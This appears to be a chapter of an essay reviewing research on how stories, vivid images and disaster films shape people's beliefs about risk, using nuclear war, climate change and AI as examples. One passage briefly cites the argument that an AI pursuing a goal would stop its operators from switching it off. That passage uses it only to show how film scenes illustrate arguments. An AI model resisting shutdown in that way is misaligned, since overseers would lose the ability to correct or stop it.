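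Theories differ on whether beliefs acquired from fiction fade. According to the standard theories of persuasion, people keep a new belief only if they have thought hard about the arguments for it, which few readers of a novel do. Theories of transportation, or absorption in a story, predict that the effect will last and may even grow. Readers at first discount a claim because it comes from fiction, then forget the source but remember the claim. Psychologists call this delayed growth a sleeper effect.

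Appel and Richter tested these predictions on 81 people at the University of Cologne. They moved "The Kidnapping" to Heidelberg, added a love story and included 16 claims about the world, eight true and eight false. A second version reversed which claims were true and which were false. Fifty-eight people read one of the two versions, and 23 read an unrelated excerpt from a novel. About half of the participants rated their beliefs immediately on a nine-point scale, and the others did so two weeks later. Compared with readers of the unrelated excerpt, those who read the false claims agreed less with the truth, by 0.34 of a point immediately and 0.61 after two weeks. The true claims had no reliable effect at either time.

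Appel and Richter conclude that the effect increased, but they tested the gap between true and false claims. That gap widened from 0.34 to 0.76, partly because agreement rose a little among people who had read the true claims. For the false claims alone, the increase from 0.34 to 0.61 is about one and a half times its standard error, and chance produces differences of that size fairly often. The two measurements also came from different people. The experiment is good evidence that false beliefs from a story can last two weeks and weaker evidence that they grow. Appel and Richter did not measure whether readers still connected the claims with the story, so the experiment did not show that forgetting caused any increase.

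### Years of exposure

An experiment usually involves one story, but people watch television for decades. In the 1970s George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed that long exposure to recurring content slowly shapes what viewers believe about the world, a process known as cultivation. In the best-known example, many studies have found that people who watch more television, where violence is common, are more afraid of becoming victims of crime. Gerbner focused on total viewing because he thought the same messages ran through most programmes. Later researchers have often studied single genres, on the grounds that science fiction fans and news viewers see rather different portrayals of the world.

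American television has tended to show scientists as good and science as dangerous, and heavy viewing is associated with both reservations about science and faith in its promise. Cultivation may also work partly through absorption. Helena Bilandzic and Rick Busselle suggested in 2008 that an absorbing story influences viewers' beliefs and, because they enjoy it, leads them to watch more of the same genre.

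Radio and television serials in Africa, Asia and Latin America have promoted literacy, equal rights and behaviour that lowers the risk of HIV. Appel and Richter cite evidence, though not from full experiments, that the effects were large and lasting. The serials' writers planned their plots around one educational aim and repeated it over many episodes, whereas disaster films have no such common plan.

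Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of the usual size of these effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled research on exposure to a single narrative and found an average correlation of 0.17 with beliefs and 0.19 with attitudes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.17 is small: a randomly chosen reader of a story will hold a belief closer to the story's than a randomly chosen non-reader about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. (This assumes groups of equal size and answers that follow a bell curve.) The difference between readers and non-readers in Green and Brock's experiment with the boy and his dog was typical, equivalent to a correlation of 0.20.

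Cultivation effects are smaller still. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) pooled five decades of research and found an average correlation of about 0.1. Differences in viewing account for roughly 1% of the variation in belief. Of two random people, the heavier viewer would hold the more television-like belief about 53% of the time. Nobody could detect a change of that size in a single viewer. Across millions of viewers, it might move an opinion poll by a few points if viewing causes the beliefs, but most of the pooled studies could not establish that it does.

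### Technologies that nobody has built

The stories in these experiments dealt with shopping malls, illness and friendship, which readers already knew something about. A survey of 1,015 American adults, carried out in February 2024 and published the following year, comes closer to unprecedented risks. The researchers asked about mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make another planet habitable for humans. Both exist only in fiction and speculation. Respondents said whether they supported developing each technology and how likely they thought its development was. They also reported how often they watched science fiction, how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching, and how closely they followed science and technology news.

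The table shows the difference in each answer associated with one extra point on each media measure, after controlling for the other media measures and for background factors such as age, education, politics and total viewing. "None" means no statistically reliable link. Support was scored from 0 to 4 and likelihood from 0 to 3.

| Media measure (0 to 3) | Support for mind uploading | Mind uploading thought likely | Support for terraforming | Terraforming thought likely |
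|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching science fiction | 0.27 | None | None | None |
| Immersion while watching | None | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Following science news | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Watching science fiction had no direct link to thinking that terraforming or mind uploading would arrive, but feeling immersed in it did. Someone who felt very immersed would rate terraforming about half a point more likely than someone who felt no immersion, and mind uploading about a quarter of a point more likely. Following science news had a stronger link than fiction did. Someone who followed it very closely would rate either technology nearly a full point more likely than someone who did not follow it at all. This counts against the idea that unrealistic expectations come mainly from films. In the years before the survey, CNN had run the caption "Yes, we can terraform Mars", and CNBC had quoted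 Elon Musk as saying that people might one day download what makes them unique.

The immersion measure partly measures viewing as well, which limits what the contrast between the two can show. The researchers asked the immersion questions only of people who watched science fiction at least a few times a month, and scored everyone else as zero. A low score could therefore mean that someone was bored by what they watched or that they hardly watched at all.

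A survey of this kind cannot show which way the influence runs, because it measures viewing, immersion and belief at the same time. Absorbing films may persuade people that terraforming is coming, but people who already expect humans to settle Mars may also find a drama about Martian settlers more absorbing. A general enthusiasm for technology, which the researchers did not measure, could also produce both the immersion and the belief. The claim that immersion "mediates" the effect of viewing does not settle the direction, because it rests on a statistical model in which viewing is assumed to come first, then immersion, then belief. The researchers acknowledge that the influence could run either way or both ways, although they doubt that many people have views on mind uploading strong enough to decide what they watch. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign people to watch different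 films and question them afterwards.

The respondents rated how likely a technology was, not how likely it was to do harm. Many of the stories are grim, but they can apparently persuade people that a technology is possible without persuading them that it is a bad idea. *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology, shows an uploaded mind suffering repeated virtual electrocution, yet people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, helped create enthusiasm for building virtual reality.

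### Where the audience has no experience of its own

Gerrig's account and Green and Brock's both imply that stories should influence people most on subjects they know nothing about. Readers can reject a false claim only if they know something that contradicts it. A student who reads that malls are dangerous can compare the claim with their own visits to malls, and a reader who stops to think can recall that toothbrushing is good for the gums. Nobody has memories of a nuclear exchange or an AI takeover to compare with a film about one.

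This prediction has less support than one might expect. The finding that a familiar setting protects readers would have supported it, but the replications did not reproduce that finding. Readers also learn errors about things they know well. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man's visit to his old college fraternity, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed. Appel and Richter list the experiment among those in which a story influenced readers whether or not they had experience of its subject. If knowledge gives so little protection, lacking it may not make much difference while someone is reading or watching.

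The lack of a precedent may matter more after the story ends. Someone who leaves a film believing that malls are dangerous will probably go to a mall again, and the fear should weaken after enough uneventful visits. Viewers have no everyday experience that could correct a belief about how an AI system would seize power, and their next impression of that danger may well come from another story. None of these experiments tested this, since the longest followed readers for two weeks and all of them used questions that had an answer or concerned ordinary life.

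## How vivid images take the place of evidence

A film can leave viewers with an image and a feeling as well as a belief. Someone who has forgotten the plot of *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a machine from the future hunts a woman through Los Angeles, may still remember a metal skull with red eyes and feel uneasy. If a pollster then asks how dangerous AI is, that person may answer based on the unease before estimating the risk.

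*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a sense that something is good or bad, which a person may or may not be conscious of. It comes quickly and automatically, as it does when most people read the word "treasure". *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed that feelings play a much larger part in decisions about risk than most theories of choice had allowed. In those theories, people work out how likely and how desirable each outcome is and then combine the two.

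### One feeling behind two judgements

People use the affect heuristic when they judge a thing's risks and benefits by the good or bad feeling it calls up. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) introduced the idea to explain why people in surveys think a technology is safer the more useful they think it is. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, since societies seldom tolerate activities that are both dangerous and useless. If a single feeling shapes both judgments, someone who dislikes pesticides will call them both dangerous and useless.

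If people rely on feeling when they have no time to think, hurrying them should strengthen their tendency to rate riskier things as less beneficial. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test.

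The second experiment is stronger. It involved 213 students in Oregon, who rated three technologies, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power and did not discuss its benefits. On a ten-point scale, its readers lowered their rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and also raised that of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. But only half of all the texts changed the judgement they were meant to change. When they did, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication with two larger studies, found the same strong negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit.

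Finucane and colleagues inferred people's feelings from the pattern of ratings in the two original experiments, without measuring them directly, and acknowledged that people might also be reasoning. If their inference is right, a frightening film can affect judgements about subjects it doesn't cover. A drama about a reactor accident could make viewers think that nuclear power produces less useful electricity, and a film about a murderous computer could make them expect less from AI in medicine.

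### Dread

Some dangers provoke much stronger feelings than others. From the 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, whether people chose to face them and whether they could kill many people at once. Many of the ratings were correlated, and a statistical analysis reduced them to two main dimensions. One, which Slovic called "dread risk", is high for hazards that people dread, cannot control and expect to be catastrophic and fatal. The other, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science.

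Laypeople's judgements of risk closely followed dread scores, while experts' judgements were closer to annual deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, whereas experts ranked it twentieth.

This gap reflects more than a conflict between emotion and reason. Whether an accident could kill 100,000 people at once matters to anyone deciding whether to build a reactor, but it can't be seen in an average of yearly deaths. For a danger that has never occurred, that average is zero and almost useless to a planner. Nuclear war and AI takeover have most of the features that produce high scores on both of Slovic's dimensions, so we would expect people to fear them intensely whenever they think about them. Wiener's claim that people neglect such dangers could still be true, because people may rarely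 think about them.

### When a 1% chance feels like a 99% chance

Feelings respond to what might happen much more than to how likely it is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people to imagine some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock and say how much they would pay to avoid it. Others did the same for an equal chance of losing $20. The median prices were as follows:

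| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People were willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing money as to avoid a 1% chance, but less than 50% more when the risk was an electric shock. By proportion, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this insensitivity to probability "probability neglect".

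The same thing happened with something pleasant. When offered either $50 or a kiss from their favourite film star, most people took the money, but when offered a 1% chance of either, most preferred the chance of the kiss. Rottenstreich and Hsee explain both results by how people weigh probabilities. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, hope or fear makes the weight people give its probability jump as soon as the outcome becomes possible. The weight then changes little across the middle range of probabilities and jumps again when the outcome becomes certain.

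*Valuing Money and Things* offers an explanation for the neglect of probability that doesn't depend on emotion. People can multiply $20 by 1%, but they have no number to multiply for a shock or a kiss. On this view, people should be insensitive to probability whenever an outcome isn't a sum of money, even if it arouses little feeling. A nuclear war arouses strong feeling and isn't a sum of money, so both accounts predict that people will neglect its probability. But if strong feeling causes the neglect, a vivid film should make it worse, whereas if the lack of a number causes it, people should neglect the probability just as much after reading a dry government report.

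Probability neglect matters a great deal for unprecedented risks. Informed people can disagree about whether the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange is 0.1% or 1%, which over 50 years is the difference between a 5% and a 39% chance. Someone judging by feeling may react to both figures in nearly the same way. A film could have its largest effect by making a disaster seem possible to viewers who had thought it impossible. After that, a correct estimate may do little to calm them.

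### The first thing that comes to mind

Researchers use a form of word association to find out what people picture when they think of a topic. They name the topic and ask for the first word, thought or image that comes to mind. The respondent then rates how good or bad that image feels. The researchers sort the answers into categories and test whether the ratings predict how dangerous respondents think the topic is. They call the images, together with the feelings attached to them, affective imagery.

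Slovic, Mark Layman and James Flynn used the method around 1990, when the American government was planning to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They asked several thousand people what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. The answers were overwhelmingly negative. Danger, death and pollution were among the most common, and hardly anyone mentioned a benefit. The engineers planning the site considered it safe, but they had to present their calculations to a public whose images of a repository came more from bombs and contamination than from anything known about buried waste.

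Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion about the climate, surveyed 673 Americans between November 2002 and February 2003. He asked for their first thought about global warming, and the most common answer was melting ice. Others mentioned heat, damage to nature or the hole in the ozone layer, which is a separate problem. Almost nobody mentioned harm to human health. Most of these images were unpleasant but remote, and the respondents considered climate change only a moderate risk. They strongly supported national and international policies to limit it but strongly opposed several carbon taxes.

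A minority of respondents pictured the destruction of the planet or the end of the world. Leiserowitz called them "alarmists", and they judged the danger to be greater than the average respondent did. An opposing group, whose first thought was that global warming was a hoax or an exaggeration, judged it to be much smaller. Across the whole sample, feelings, images and values were strongly related to perceived risk and to support for policies.

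The survey can't show that the images caused the judgements, because someone who has read the science and concluded that climate change is very dangerous will probably give a dire image when asked for one. Word association also doesn't reveal where an image came from. The apocalyptic answers could have come from films, sermons, news reports or scientific warnings, but not from *The Day After Tomorrow*, the disaster film whose audience Leiserowitz later studied, because it was released in 2004, after the survey.

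### The Terminator in the newspaper

In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky recalls that when the Future of Life Institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". Javorsky is director of futures at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI and nuclear weapons. The picture misrepresented the institute's concern because it showed a malevolent enemy with a face, and Javorsky says that real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent. A reader who glanced at the page could have come away frightened of the wrong thing, or convinced that the institute was worried about something fictional.

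Editors had practical reasons for the choice. The Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* points out that AI is hard to photograph. The obvious alternatives are screens and lines of code. The habit is also older than the current interest in AI. *Robots and Code*, a study of German news media, cites earlier research that found the press often illustrated nanotechnology with futuristic pictures from science fiction.

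Javorsky was speaking from memory, and systematic counts have produced more mixed results. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release. The images showed people more often than robots. Among the earlier studies it reviews, one found people in 72% of the *New York Times*'s AI pictures and 85% of those in *China Daily*, although pictures of the technology itself usually showed humanoid robots. Another, based on automated image analysis, found that robots were the most common type of picture and became more common between 2015 and 2019. None of these counts contradicts Javorsky, because they cover AI news in general, most of which isn't about catastrophe.

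Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether pictures of AI change opinions about it. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults, all of whom read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both statements and some neither. The researchers separately assigned each person to see no picture, the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking real robots, or the film villains Skynet, a Terminator and Ultron. Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

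On average, the pictures had no statistically significant effect on support, and the sentences had a small one. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, and 2.50 among those who read no sentence. Neither of the first two groups differed reliably from the third. But the effect of a picture depended on the sentence beside it. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence came with the film villains. Those were the most extreme of sixteen combinations, so the half-point gap probably overstates the usual effect of matching words and pictures. The interaction between sentence and picture explained only about 1% of the variation in support.

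The result may be weak because almost everyone already knew the Terminator. A reminder adds little to an image that people have carried for decades, and the experiment could not measure how the films had already affected them. Pictures may also push people in different directions. *GMO pictures may reinforce existing views, deepening the divide* (Sissa Medialab, 2026) describes an experiment in which pictures of genetically modified organisms tended to strengthen whatever attitude people already held. If a picture of the Terminator makes worried readers more worried and sceptical readers more dismissive, the average may hardly change. The survey also asked about support for AI, not about how dangerous people thought it was, and people can support AI while thinking it dangerous.

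Newer experiments have looked more closely at feelings, though without film villains. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 868 people in Germany read an article that presented AI as either progress or a risk, report their emotions, and then use a chatbot. The hopeful article reduced fear, and less fearful people judged the chatbot more favourably. In a companion experiment, 862 people only read an article, and the hopeful version increased trust in AI directly. The effects were modest, and the researchers warn that their samples were probably too small to detect weak indirect effects such as those that work through fear. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, an online experiment with 1,256 people, Reani, He and Bao (2026) found that human-like design made a financial advice system seem less risky because it increased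 trust. A human-like appearance is therefore not frightening in itself, and people who fear the Terminator are presumably reacting to what it does in the films.

### What a picture can stand for

*A Clearer Picture*, an experiment on war reporting by Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, found that news images shown alone changed opinions and intentions more than text did. A news photograph of a war normally records something that happened. The viewer's feeling may be out of proportion, but it is a response to a real event, and other evidence can show how typical the scene was. A photograph of Hiroshima in August 1945, for example, is evidence of what one atomic bomb does to a city.

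No photograph exists of a nuclear war between two heavily armed states, but an artist can draw a modern city after such an attack using the known effects of blast, heat and radiation. The drawing illustrates an argument that readers can check without it, and if the argument's calculations are wrong, the drawing should no longer persuade them. A film scene in which a computer prevents its operators from switching it off can likewise illustrate the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if someone turns it off. The scene makes the argument easier to grasp but gives no further reason to accept it.

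The Terminator's designers chose its red-eyed skull because it looked frightening, and researchers who worry about losing control of AI do not generally predict a machine that hates people. A picture like this adds no fact or argument to an article, but readers can easily mistake the fear it arouses for a response to the article's evidence. They can guard against this by asking what would be left of the case without the picture.

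The same image can be evidence for one claim but not for another. A mushroom cloud is good evidence that nuclear weapons are destructive, but no evidence that anyone will use them next year. Probability neglect does the most harm in such cases, because people who feel how terrible an outcome would be may think they have learned how likely it is.

### Why numbers may not be enough

People would not necessarily judge these risks better if they felt nothing. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that the feelings attached to images of future outcomes make decisions faster and more accurate. Finucane and colleagues recount that he based this partly on patients who made worse decisions after brain damage deprived them of such feelings. People can also know about a danger but feel too little to act on it, as in the mass numbing that Wiener describes.

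Most of Leiserowitz's respondents accepted that the climate was warming, but they pictured ice melting a long way away, and few worried most about their own families or communities. If climate change threatened people more than those images suggested, a photograph of a hospital during a heatwave would have brought their feelings closer to the facts. Slovic has long argued that statistics about mass death fail to move people unless something gives the numbers emotional meaning. Fiction is one of the few ways to do that for an event with no survivors to interview or photograph.

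Feeling is a poor guide to scale as well as to probability. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, compared people who value things by calculation with people who value them by feeling. People offered more money to save four endangered pandas than to save one when dots represented the pandas, but about the same amount when they saw photographs. A moving film about nuclear war may therefore persuade its audience that such a war is worth preventing, yet leave them unable to feel the difference between losing one city and losing every city.

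## What nuclear and climate disaster films changed in their audiences

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers asked people to read or watch something. Cinema and television audiences choose what they watch, and they also hear about films from friends and newspapers. Researchers have had two good chances to study such audiences before and after a disaster film. *The Day After*, a drama about people in Kansas and Missouri living through a nuclear war, aired on the American network ABC on 20 November 1983. *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which global warming sets off a sudden ice age, opened in about 80 countries at the end of May 2004. Both were natural experiments, in which the treatment is an event that researchers do not control.

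### What people expected in 1983

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, more than had watched any earlier television film. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, describes what the two sides of the nuclear debate expected from the film. Campaigners for a "nuclear freeze", who wanted the superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, obtained advance copies and organized viewing parties to recruit members. One of them boasted to a reporter that the network was in effect giving their cause $7 million worth of advertising.

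Supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by keeping the ability to retaliate, also expected the film to have a large effect, and dreaded that effect. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Both sides assumed that viewers would act on what they saw.

Psychiatrists prepared for psychological casualties among viewers. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, recall that the American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies issued warnings, and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff for the occasion. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, cleared their appointments for the following day. But hardly anyone rang the hotlines set up for distressed viewers. One operator in the Washington area said that people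 seemed to have reacted thoughtfully rather than panicked.

The film upset people, at least briefly. Daniel and colleagues gave standard mood questionnaires to 37 people just before and just after they watched it. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility also rose. Three days later, scores were back near their starting level among the 19 people who returned the last questionnaire. The other 18 may have been more upset or just busier. The sample was also unusual, since most participants came from screenings at a church and a medical school, and 13 of the 37 were already active in groups that tried to raise awareness of nuclear war.

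Daniel and colleagues compared these scores with those from an earlier study of a film about woodworking shop accidents. That film had raised men's anxiety by 14 points on the same scale, while *The Day After* raised it by 11. The difference means little because the newer sample included only 13 men, but there is no sign that the film about nuclear war frightened men more than the one about workshop accidents. Daniel and colleagues suggest that the accidents may have seemed closer to everyday life, or that viewers shut out a catastrophe too large to take in.

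### Why the surveys of *The Day After* disagree

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran two random national telephone surveys on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, one before the film and one after it. They found no change in views on armaments or nuclear war. They also found no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons in messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The only unexpected change was a rise in support for President Reagan, similar to the "rally round the flag" effect that presidents often see during an international crisis.

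Secretary of State George Shultz's live appearance on ABC directly after the film may help explain the rally. He said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, which he called the basis of American policy for decades. Viewers who stayed had just seen a horrifying war and then heard a calm official explain that the government was preventing one. Overpeck also mentions a poll reported in *Time* magazine, in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching and more thought nuclear war unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman had expected a vivid film about accidental nuclear war to make one seem more probable. A single magazine poll is weak evidence against them, but it suggests that reassurance after a film can outweigh the film's effect.

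The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast of the nuclear war film *The Day After*. What people knew about nuclear war and how much attention they gave it changed more than their attitudes did. The news coverage and discussion around the film had more influence than the film itself.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, describe larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking about much more than government policy. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the other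 changes also appeared among people who had not watched it.

The findings differ partly because researchers asked about different things. Someone can think about nuclear war more often, and feel worse about it, without changing their mind about missiles. The date of the first interview also matters. Suppose 40% of people often think about nuclear war in early November, press coverage then raises this to 50%, and the film adds another 5 points among its viewers. Researchers would measure a 15-point rise among viewers if they first interviewed them in early November, but only a 5-point rise if they first interviewed them just before the film.

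| Date of first survey | Rise among viewers | Rise among non-viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Early November | 15 points | 10 points |
| Evening of the broadcast | 5 points | None |

Both surveys would be accurate, but the early one measures the effect of the whole public event, while the late one measures the effect of the film alone. Schofield and Pavelchak's design resembles the early survey, and Crossen and colleagues' design resembles the late one. A survey taken the same night also misses whatever people conclude after talking to friends for a week.

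Non-viewers' attitudes can even move in the opposite direction from viewers'. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) questioned 63 students before and after they saw the film, along with 316 who had not seen it. The viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while the non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the publicity led non-viewers to think about nuclear war too, and that what they imagined was less grim than the film. If so, the publicity changed the comparison group, and the gap between the groups exaggerates the film's effect on its viewers.

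### More worried, but less sure it would happen

Scientists disagreed about *The Day After Tomorrow* before its release, as campaigners had about the earlier film. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006) quotes the geochemist Michael Molitor, who thought it would do more for the climate issue than anything he had ever done. Wallace Broecker, who first connected ocean currents with abrupt climate shifts, called it "wolf-crying science". In the film, melting ice shuts down the Atlantic current that warms Europe, a wave drowns Manhattan, and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Scientists in 2004 did not rule out a shutdown of the current, but it could not physically cause an ice age that quickly.

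Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, approached people who had just bought tickets at a cinema in Norwich, England. Of these, 301 completed questionnaires before and after the film. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale: 26% of viewers became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and 61% gave the same answer twice.

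Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film was not about either. Concern about poverty, AIDS, terrorism and genetically modified food did not change reliably. This fits the idea that a feeling about one danger spreads to others that people associate with it. Lowe and colleagues similarly suggest that the public treats environmental problems as connected.

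In the Norwich study, viewers rated how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetime both before and after the film, and their average answer fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. They rated the likelihood of the sudden change shown in the film only afterwards, at 4.34, so the study can't show whether the film changed that rating. The study's summary says that the film reduced belief in the likelihood of extreme events, which is a broader claim than these answers support.

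A larger study in Germany found a clearer drop. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, matched questionnaires from 1,118 people who saw the film in six cities. Some of their results are as follows:

| Answer | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Climate change is rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| It is extremely dangerous for humanity | 56.1% | 56.5% |
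| It is extremely dangerous for Germany | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| Humanity can still hold it back, at least partly | 44.7% | 55.1% |
| Germany should strengthen its climate efforts | 80.1% | 80.9% |

Half of the people who had called climate change "very probable" before the film called it "rather probable" after it. Careless answering is an unlikely explanation, because random changes would tend to cancel out and leave the totals roughly unchanged. Few viewers became outright sceptics. The share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9.1% to 11.4%.

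Reusswig and colleagues had expected the opposite result. They suggest, in what they call a highly speculative explanation, that Germans had pictured climate change as slow warming and did not recognize it in a sudden freeze. Viewers may have thought that if this was climate change, perhaps it would not happen after all. Participants in Norwich reasoned similarly a month later, and one asked how the world could possibly freeze in a day. An ice age is an atypical example of global warming, and Sloman's experiments on unpacking found that atypical examples can lower the judged probability of a whole category.

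The wording of the question may explain the different answers instead. Reusswig and colleagues deliberately asked about "climate change" without saying what kind or by when. Before the film, many people probably took this to mean gradual warming, and afterwards some may have taken it to mean what they had just seen. If so, they were judging a different event, and their opinion of gradual warming may not have changed.

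Whichever explanation is right, viewers in both countries became more worried in some respects but less sure that climate change would happen or that they would live to see it. These reactions are compatible because a film can make an outcome seem both worse and less likely, and worry depends more on how bad the outcome is than on how likely it is.

### Which dangers viewers remembered

The German questionnaire also listed possible consequences of climate change and asked which were the most dangerous. Before the film, 10.7% of viewers chose cold waves, and afterwards 30.6% did. The share choosing rising seas increased from 36.6% to 47.8%, and the share choosing storms rose by a few points. Fewer people chose heat, drought, food shortages, pests or the loss of species, none of which the film showed.

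This finding is some of the best evidence from a real audience that a film can draw attention to the dangers it shows and away from those it leaves out. Heat and drought were among the better-founded dangers on the list, while Reusswig and colleagues themselves judged a new ice age in the northern hemisphere very improbable or simply false. But viewers were naming the consequences they thought most dangerous, not estimating probabilities. Someone who had just watched people freeze to death could reasonably think extreme cold would be terrible without expecting it to happen.

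Viewers also learned some accurate science. When asked for an example of something they had learned, 19% of those who answered mentioned the role of ocean currents, which many had not heard of before. The most common kind of answer, at 22%, was about ways to prevent climate change, such as ratifying the Kyoto Protocol or cycling more. The film hardly mentions prevention, so these viewers must have drawn on what they already knew.

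In the German study, 79% of viewers thought the film exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, 11% thought it simply showed what climate science had found, and 10% called it pure fiction. About a third of those who called it pure fiction thought climate change improbable, compared with 9% in each of the other groups. They may have dismissed the danger because they dismissed the film, or they may already have been sceptical before seeing it.

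One participant in Norwich complained that you could not tell "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and said the film would have had a stronger effect if you could. Several people would have trusted a BBC production more. Viewers who cannot tell the science from the invention have to accept too much or reject too much, and both seem to have happened in these audiences.

### What happened in the United States

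Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* and again four weeks later. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), he reports that the film had a considerable effect on how its viewers perceived the risks of climate change. He included extra filmgoers in the sample because a random sample of the public would have contained few of them.

*The Day After Tomorrow* reached a much smaller share of Americans than *The Day After*, which more than half of American adults watched on one night. Reusswig and colleagues put the climate film's worldwide takings at $540 million, about a third of it from the United States. At about $6 a ticket, the American share comes to some 30 million tickets, or one for every ten people. Even if the film made an extra 10% of its viewers worried about the climate, the national figure would rise by only one percentage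 point, which an ordinary opinion poll could not distinguish from chance.

A film can reach many more people through the news. Reusswig and colleagues cite a count by Leiserowitz in which *The Day After Tomorrow* received more American media coverage than the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In a 2009 paper, Sol Hart and Leiserowitz found that visits to websites about global warming increased around the time of the film's release. Web traffic is good evidence that the film attracted attention, because it records what people did rather than what they told an interviewer. It cannot show who the visitors were, or whether they left more worried or reassured that the science was less alarming than the film.

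### Why the effects are hard to measure

In all of these studies, people chose whether to watch. Among the German filmgoers, 36% went partly out of interest in the climate, compared with only 5% in Norwich. The German audience was already a little more convinced than the public. Before the film, 91% thought climate change at least rather probable, while about 85% of people in a representative German survey from the same period were convinced that it would happen. Questioning the same people before and after the film keeps this difference from being mistaken for an effect of the film, but it does not show how the film would have affected people who stayed at home.

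Neither cinema study had a control group that saw a different film or none at all. Reusswig and colleagues say they dropped theirs for lack of time and money, and they warn readers to be cautious about the word "impact". Little besides the film is likely to change someone's opinion of the climate in two hours, but answering the same questions twice might, because people may try to be consistent or guess what the researchers hope to hear. In Norwich, the interviewers said they came from the University of East Anglia and did not mention its climate research centre. The German team said it was from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. If anyone was trying to please the Potsdam researchers, the fall in perceived probability is even more striking, because it went against what the researchers expected.

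Films could do little to change some opinions because most people already held them. By 1982, some polls found that as many as 8 in 10 Americans supported a nuclear freeze, and in a late 1981 poll, three-quarters expected a nuclear war within a few years. Those who did not yet support a freeze were presumably the hardest to persuade. The German question about climate policy could also register little change. Four in five people had chosen the strongest answer before the film, so they could only choose it again, even if they came out wanting much more from their government.

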